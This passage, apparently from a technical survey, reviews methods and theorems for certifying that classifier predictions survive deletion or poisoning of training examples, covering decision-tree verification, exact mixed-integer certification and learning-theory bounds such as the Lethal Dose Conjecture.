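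For larger trees, Antidote tracks the examples that could reach each point on the target's path and how many of them might be missing. It calculates the best and worst possible score for each question and rules out a question only if another is certain to score better. It then follows the target through every remaining question. Antidote can ignore the rest of the tree because only the target's path affects its prediction.

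When several questions are possible, the tool can merge the resulting groups of examples or analyse them separately. Merging is fast but loses precision. In one case, two questions lead to groups of five examples that share one member, and each group may be missing one example. The merged group has nine examples, and the tool must allow for five of them to be missing.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on MNIST images of ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images. For decision trees of depth two, which are 97.6 per cent accurate, they proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would stay the same after deleting any 64 training images, or 0.5 per cent of the training set. Each proof took about 13 minutes on average. They also proved that one prediction would survive any 192 deletions, which would require training about 10⁴³² trees to check by brute force.

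The proofs get harder as the tree gets deeper. On black-and-white versions of the images, they took less than a second on average for trees with one question and about 15 minutes for trees with four questions in a row. The original greyscale images allow many more possible questions, and no proof for three questions in a row finished within an hour, even when only 0.05 per cent of the training examples could be missing. A prediction may be safe even if Antidote fails to prove it, because the tool's analysis includes some combinations that no real deletion could produce.

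A deeper decision tree can be more stable than a shallower one. On Iris, a small dataset of three flower species, a tree with one question has a leaf split evenly between two species. Deleting a single training example can break the tie and change the prediction for every input that reaches that leaf. A second question separates the two species and makes the predictions more stable.

### Exact answers for small models

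Mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can avoid the errors that build up in Abstract Gradient Training. Each training example gets a variable that is 1 if the adversary deletes it and 0 otherwise, and the number of deletions can't exceed the budget. Other equations reproduce each training step without the deleted examples. A solver then looks for the deletions that change the result most, ruling out many combinations at once.

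While it runs, the solver tracks the best attack it has found and a limit that no attack can exceed. The budget is large enough if that attack flips the target's prediction, and too small if even an attack at the limit would not flip it. When the best attack reaches the limit, it is the worst case for that budget, so repeating the search with different budgets would give the exact number of deletions needed.

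Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 paper includes the equations for deletion, but its experiment with the exact method flips a single label instead. For a model with 10 parameters trained on 128 half-moons points, Abstract Gradient Training gave parameter ranges with a total width of 339.7. The exact method reduced this to 15.3, and each end of every range was a value that some label flip actually produced. The exact method took 54 minutes, compared with about two seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

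In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove the remaining error by including the model's final predictions in the same optimisation problem. They call this the first method for standard gradient training that can find the best possible attack and prove that none is better. It covers altered and replaced examples, but would need the equations from the earlier paper to cover deletion.

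The tests covered only linear models trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a half-moons dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips did the most damage, for attacks of up to five flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100, so this is much faster than trying them all. For six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid limit on the damage, but couldn't show that any attack reached it. Methods based on ranges gave no useful guarantee in any of these tests, because each example has so much influence in such a small training set.

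## How the necessary budget grows with the training set

Each guarantee so far applies to one particular training set. Learning theory studies how fast the budget b can grow with the number of examples m before an adversary can change most predictions. Most of the theorems concern adversaries who replace or relabel examples, so each proof must be checked to see whether it also covers deletion.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

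Gao and colleagues assume that some rule in a PAC-learnable class makes no mistakes, so the error rate without an attack can fall towards zero. They prove that if b/m shrinks towards zero as m grows, the class stays learnable even against an adversary who knows the target. The learner can also certify its predictions, and for most inputs the certificate covers all b changes.

For m training examples and a budget of b changes, the proof uses a vote among classifiers trained on √(mb) separate parts of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. Each part has √(m/b) examples, and the b changes can affect at most a fraction √(b/m) of the parts. With a million examples and a budget of 100, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the adversary can affect 1 per cent of them. With 100 million examples and a budget of 1,000, each part has about 316 examples, and the adversary can affect 0.3 per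 cent of the parts. More data therefore improves each classifier and weakens the attack.

Gao and colleagues state the theorem for replacing examples, but note that the proof extends to adding or removing them, so it covers deletion. Hashing only an example's contents would send every copy of it to the same part, and the parts would no longer be random samples of the data. Gao and colleagues therefore number the copies and hash each one together with its number. Deleting one of ten copies leaves copies 1 to 9, whichever one the adversary picked, so the deletion still affects only one part.

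The subsampling described in the first section is enough against an adversary who doesn't know the random seed. If a single classifier is trained on √(m/b) random examples, the chance that any of them has been changed is at most √(b/m). This method gives no certificates, but the classifier it produces belongs to the original class, while a vote among classifiers may not.

Both results show that some learner withstands the attack. They don't show that an ordinary model trained on all the data does.

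### A constant share of the data

The result reverses if the adversary can change a constant share of the examples, however small. Gao and colleagues' counterexample uses half-spaces, rules that separate two classes with a plane through the origin. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the origin with positive labels and one below it with negative labels, so a horizontal plane separates the classes. The adversary flips every label on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane now fits the altered data perfectly.

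As in Barash and colleagues' theorem, the altered data look like a clean sample from a different distribution, so a good learner of half-spaces outputs a rule close to the tilted plane and misclassifies the target. The same attack works for almost every target, so the error rate under attack approaches 100 per cent.

Deleting the two arcs has a much weaker effect. Both planes then fit the remaining examples, so the data give no reason to prefer the tilted one. A learner that breaks ties badly might still choose it, but a support vector machine would stay with an almost horizontal plane because it picks the plane farthest from the nearest examples. This proof therefore doesn't show that deleting a constant share of the data defeats half-spaces.

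For deletion, there is a simple lower bound. Suppose all the labels are correct and the learner always returns a rule from its class that makes as few mistakes as possible on the remaining examples. The true rule makes none, whatever the adversary deletes, so the learner never returns a rule that contradicts a remaining example. To get the target misclassified, the adversary must choose some rule that misclassifies it and delete every example that contradicts that rule. The deletion cost is therefore at least

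the smallest number of training examples that contradict any one rule misclassifying the target.

This number measures how redundant the data is, meaning how many examples independently rule out the wrong answer. For a fixed target and data source, it grows in proportion to the training set size m.

Another of Gao and colleagues' results lets us calculate the necessary budget for half-spaces when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. If the target lies at an angle θ from the true plane, any half-space that misclassifies it must be tilted by at least θ, and so misclassifies at least θ/180° of all inputs. For a target 9 degrees from the plane, that is 5 per cent, so with 10,000 examples the adversary must delete about 500. For replacement, the same argument guarantees a minimum of only about 250, because one replacement can remove an example that contradicts the wrong rule and add one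 that contradicts the right rule.

In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies close to any plane through its centre, so a typical target has less protection. With 100 features, the median angle is about 4 degrees and the minimum number of deletions falls to about 215. Gao and colleagues prove that, with d features and enough data, at least 99 per cent of predictions can be correct and certified against m/(502√d) replacements, but that flipping 20m/√d labels defeats at least 99 per cent of predictions. The two budgets differ by a factor of about 10,000, but both are proportional to m/√d.

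The lower bound is useless for classes that can fit any labels. Such a class contains a rule that fits every training example and still misclassifies the target, so the number of contradicting examples is zero. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) describes the same difficulty for learners that guarantee a correct answer despite poisoning. Such a learner has to abstain whenever two rules without training errors disagree on the target. Large neural networks can usually fit any labels, so their robustness to deletion must come from which of the many fitting rules training tends to find.

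### Are more accurate models easier to attack?

Gao and colleagues also attacked four models trained on MNIST: logistic regression, a two-layer neural network, a small convolutional network and a larger one, AlexNet. The more accurate models tended to be less robust. Gao and colleagues suggest that these models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to change their prediction for one particular input.

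All four models faced an adversary who adds b copies of the target, labelled with the model's second choice. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, improved accuracy without an attack but lowered it under attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a large k was slightly less accurate without an attack but withstood the attack better. In a separate test, such a classifier was still about 80 per cent accurate against 100 replacements.

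Deletion was tested only on nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the finding about accuracy may not apply to deletion attacks. An accurate model is vulnerable to planted copies because it fits them, but a deletion attack plants nothing. A model that can learn a label from very few examples might even be harder to attack by deletion, since it could still learn the label from the few that remain.

### The best possible error rate

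Gao and colleagues' counterexample applies only to learners whose error without an attack keeps falling towards zero as the data grow. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without this requirement, the lowest error rate any learner can guarantee is of order ηd when the adversary can replace a share η of the examples, where d now stands for the VC dimension of the class.

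The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line. They can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

The upper bound again comes from voting. The learner cuts the data into parts of about 1/(7η) examples and trains a classifier on each, so the adversary can reach about a seventh of the parts. A known learning algorithm has an average error of at most about 7ηd when trained on one part. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than a sixth of the classifiers are wrong about a random target is at most six times that, or 42ηd. Otherwise, at most a sixth are wrong and the adversary can corrupt at most another sixth, so a majority still votes for the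 right answer.

For half-spaces in three dimensions, which also have a VC dimension of 3, the bound is 12.6 per cent when η = 0.1 per cent. Each part has about 143 examples, and a larger training set only adds more parts. The learner's error without an attack therefore need not fall to zero, so Gao and colleagues' counterexample doesn't apply.

For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is very common, and each of the others makes up η/2 of the data. The labels are random, so the learner can't infer one input's label from another's. When the target is one of the rare inputs, the adversary's budget is usually large enough to relabel every copy of it, and the learner can't tell which label is true.

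Deletion works just as well in this construction. Suppose ten rare inputs each make up 0.5 per cent of 10,000 examples. Each appears about 50 times, so a budget of 1 per cent, or 100 deletions, is enough to remove every copy of the target. The learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time. Rare inputs make up 5 per cent of the targets, so the adversary forces an error rate of about 2.5 per cent.

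The lower bound of order ηd therefore holds for deletion alone. The upper bound also holds for deletion, with different constants, if a hash assigns the examples to parts. So for the worst possible data, deletion is as powerful as replacement up to a constant factor. That factor could be large, since the constants that Hanneke and colleagues prove for replacement range from 1/32 to 42.

Noisy labels make the adversary's task easier, because the number of deletions needed to switch a learner that follows the majority depends on the majority label's surplus rather than the total number of copies. Suppose one input appears 1,000 times, 520 with label A and 480 with label B. The learner switches to B after 41 deletions of copies labelled A, whereas erasing the input altogether takes 1,000 deletions.

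Hanneke and colleagues show that when no rule in the class is perfect, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best rule. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues prove that randomised learners can do better. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable error exceeds the best rule's by about √(dη), even if the adversary sees the learner's random choices. For d = 10 and η = 0.01 per cent, √(dη) is about 3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for dη. Because their adversary can corrupt examples, the lower bound may rely on changes that deletion can't make, so the upper bound is more informative about deletion.

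### When about the square root of m is enough

For large m, Gao and colleagues' theorem makes a budget of √m harmless to most predictions of a suitable learner. An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider a fixed target and any deterministic learner. Let ε be the probability that a random clean training set leads the learner to misclassify the target. By replacing at most

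√(m ln(1/(εγ)))

examples with other correctly labelled ones, an adversary can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ.

With 50,000 examples, 679 replacements are enough to raise the chance of an error from 1 to 99 per cent. With 5 million examples, 6,786 are enough, which is ten times as many but a tenth of the share of the training set. Because of the logarithm in the formula, 679 is about three times the square root of 50,000. With exactly √m replacements, the formula never guarantees any increase.

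The proof uses concentration of measure, which coin tosses illustrate. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least 5,100 heads is about 2 per cent. But about 98 per cent of all sequences have at least 4,900 heads, so changing at most 200 tosses can bring almost any sequence up to 5,100. The same holds for any set of outcomes that isn't extremely unlikely, as long as each outcome consists of many independent draws, as a training set does. If a share ε of all training sets make the learner fail on the target, then all but a share e^(−b²/m)/ε are within b replacements of one that does. Setting e^(−b²/m)/ε equal to γ gives the formula.

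This proves only that a suitable training set exists nearby. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, unless ε is extremely small. The algorithm goes through the examples in order, estimates how replacing each one would affect the chance of failure, and uses that estimate to decide whether to replace it.

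The starting error ε explains why the two theorems don't conflict. Suppose a million examples are split into 1,000 parts, and each part's classifier independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right about the target. Then ε, the chance that most of the classifiers are wrong, is at most e^(−320). According to the formula, raising that chance to 99 per cent takes about 18,000 replacements, compared with about 3,000 if ε were 1 per cent. A typical vote of 900 to 100 guarantees the prediction against about 200 replacements, far fewer than 18,000.

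Voting thus protects targets on which the learner almost never fails. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the usual proofs of learnability only show that the error shrinks like some power of 1/m. The logarithm of such a number is small, so these proofs don't rule out an attack with a budget close to √m.

### Does the square-root attack work with deletions alone?

The proof replaces training examples with fresh ones, keeping the size of the training set fixed, so it doesn't cover deletion. No version for deletion alone can hold for every learner. Suppose a learner misclassifies the target only when the training set contains one particular unusual example, which happens in 1 per cent of random training sets. An adversary who can replace examples can add it to any training set, but one who can only delete examples can't cause the error in the 99 per cent of sets that lack it.

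The attack does carry over to deletion when the learner fails because it has too few examples of some kind. Suppose it misclassifies the target whenever the training set contains fewer than a threshold number of supporting examples. Across random training sets of m examples, the count of supporting examples varies by at most about √m. If the learner fails 1 per cent of the time, the threshold can't be far below the average count, and deleting the surplus supporting examples brings the count below the threshold. With 50,000 training examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such variation, shows that 679 deletions are enough for 99 per cent of training sets, the same number as for replacement.

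Few theorems cover adversaries who can only delete data. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) defines a "subtractive" adversary who sees a sample and removes a limited share of it, but the learner there estimates a probability distribution rather than classifying a target. There seems to be no published deletion-only version of the square-root theorem for a single prediction.

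### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that the necessary budget depends on how hard the target is to learn as well as on the number of training examples, m. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the target's label reliably. Under the conjecture, no learner can withstand more than on the order of m/n insertions and deletions.

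Suppose a training set of 50,000 examples covers 1,000 unrelated facts, with 50 examples of each. A random sample needs on the order of 1,000 examples to include a given fact. A sample of 1,000 includes it 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 3,000 includes it 95 per cent of the time. The ratio m/n is therefore about 50. If all 50 examples of one fact are deleted, or 0.1 per cent of the data, the learner can only guess at that fact. Deleting 49 of them would not be enough, as with Cianfarani and Cohen's memorising learner.

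The paper proves the conjecture in three settings. The first, called instance memorization, generalizes this example, and its proof uses only deletions. The other two proofs use changes that deletion can't always reproduce.

In the second setting, there are k kinds of input, each with its own label, and the learner has to work out which label belongs to which kind. The adversary swaps the target's label with another throughout the training set, which changes about 2m/k examples. Deleting all m/k examples of the target's kind is not enough, because the learner can work out the missing label by elimination. Deleting a second kind as well brings the total to 2m/k deletions and leaves two possible labels, so the learner has a 50 per cent chance of an error. The number of deletions is of the same order as the number of label changes, but the learner still does better than guessing among all k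 labels.

In the third setting, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution around a centre, and the right label is that of the centre nearest to the target. The adversary changes some examples of a rival class so that its centre appears closer to the target. Moving the centre by a tenth of a standard deviation requires changing about 4 per cent of the class. If the learner finds each centre by averaging, deleting the 4.5 per cent of the class farthest from the target along the direction of the shift has about the same effect. But this visibly cuts off one tail of the distribution, which a more careful learner could detect. To imitate the shifted distribution closely, up to three standard deviations from the old centre, the adversary would have to delete about 25 per cent of the class.

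All three proofs compare two possible worlds in which the target has different labels. If samples from the two worlds differ in a share δ of examples, a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an adversary can make data from one world look like data from the other by changing about δm of the m training examples. A target that takes many examples to learn is therefore easy to attack. An adversary who can only delete also needs the real data to already contain, in sufficient numbers, everything that would appear in the other world.

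The conjecture thus limits what a learner can withstand from an adversary who can both insert and delete. The limit may be higher if the adversary can only delete. A vote over m/n parts, the number given by Wang and Feizi's rule, withstands on the order of m/n changes, including deletions. In the example with 1,000 facts, about 32 of 50 parts would contain the fact. If the classifiers trained on the other parts scatter their guesses over many labels, the vote's prediction is guaranteed to survive about 15 deletions, while erasing the fact takes 50.

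One experiment in the paper tests whether a more robust defence always comes from a learner that needs fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifiers had appeared much more robust than voting when low accuracy was acceptable. These classifiers compared images by hand-designed features that describe the direction of edges. Voting classifiers became about as robust when they used the same features, so the advantage had come from the features.

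The conjecture leaves out an unknown constant factor, so it is hard to test on real predictions. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, classifiers trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were right 56 per cent of the time. If n is about 1,000 for a typical image, then m/n is 50, while *Datamodels* needed 250 deletions to flip half of its targets. The unknown constant could easily explain this fivefold difference, and the two experiments also used different networks.

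Progress since 2022 has been limited, and a general proof of the original conjecture does not seem to have appeared. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) discusses extending the conjecture from one target to a whole distribution. Averaging the budgets for individual targets assumes that each target has its own poisoned examples, but an attack on overall accuracy has to use the same ones for every input.

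If the conjecture is right, a larger training set protects a prediction only to the extent that it adds redundancy. Suppose the training set with 1,000 facts grows from 50,000 to 500,000 examples. If the new examples repeat the same facts, erasing a fact means deleting its 500 examples. If they cover 9,000 new facts instead, erasing any one fact still means deleting 50 examples, now only 0.01 per cent of the data.
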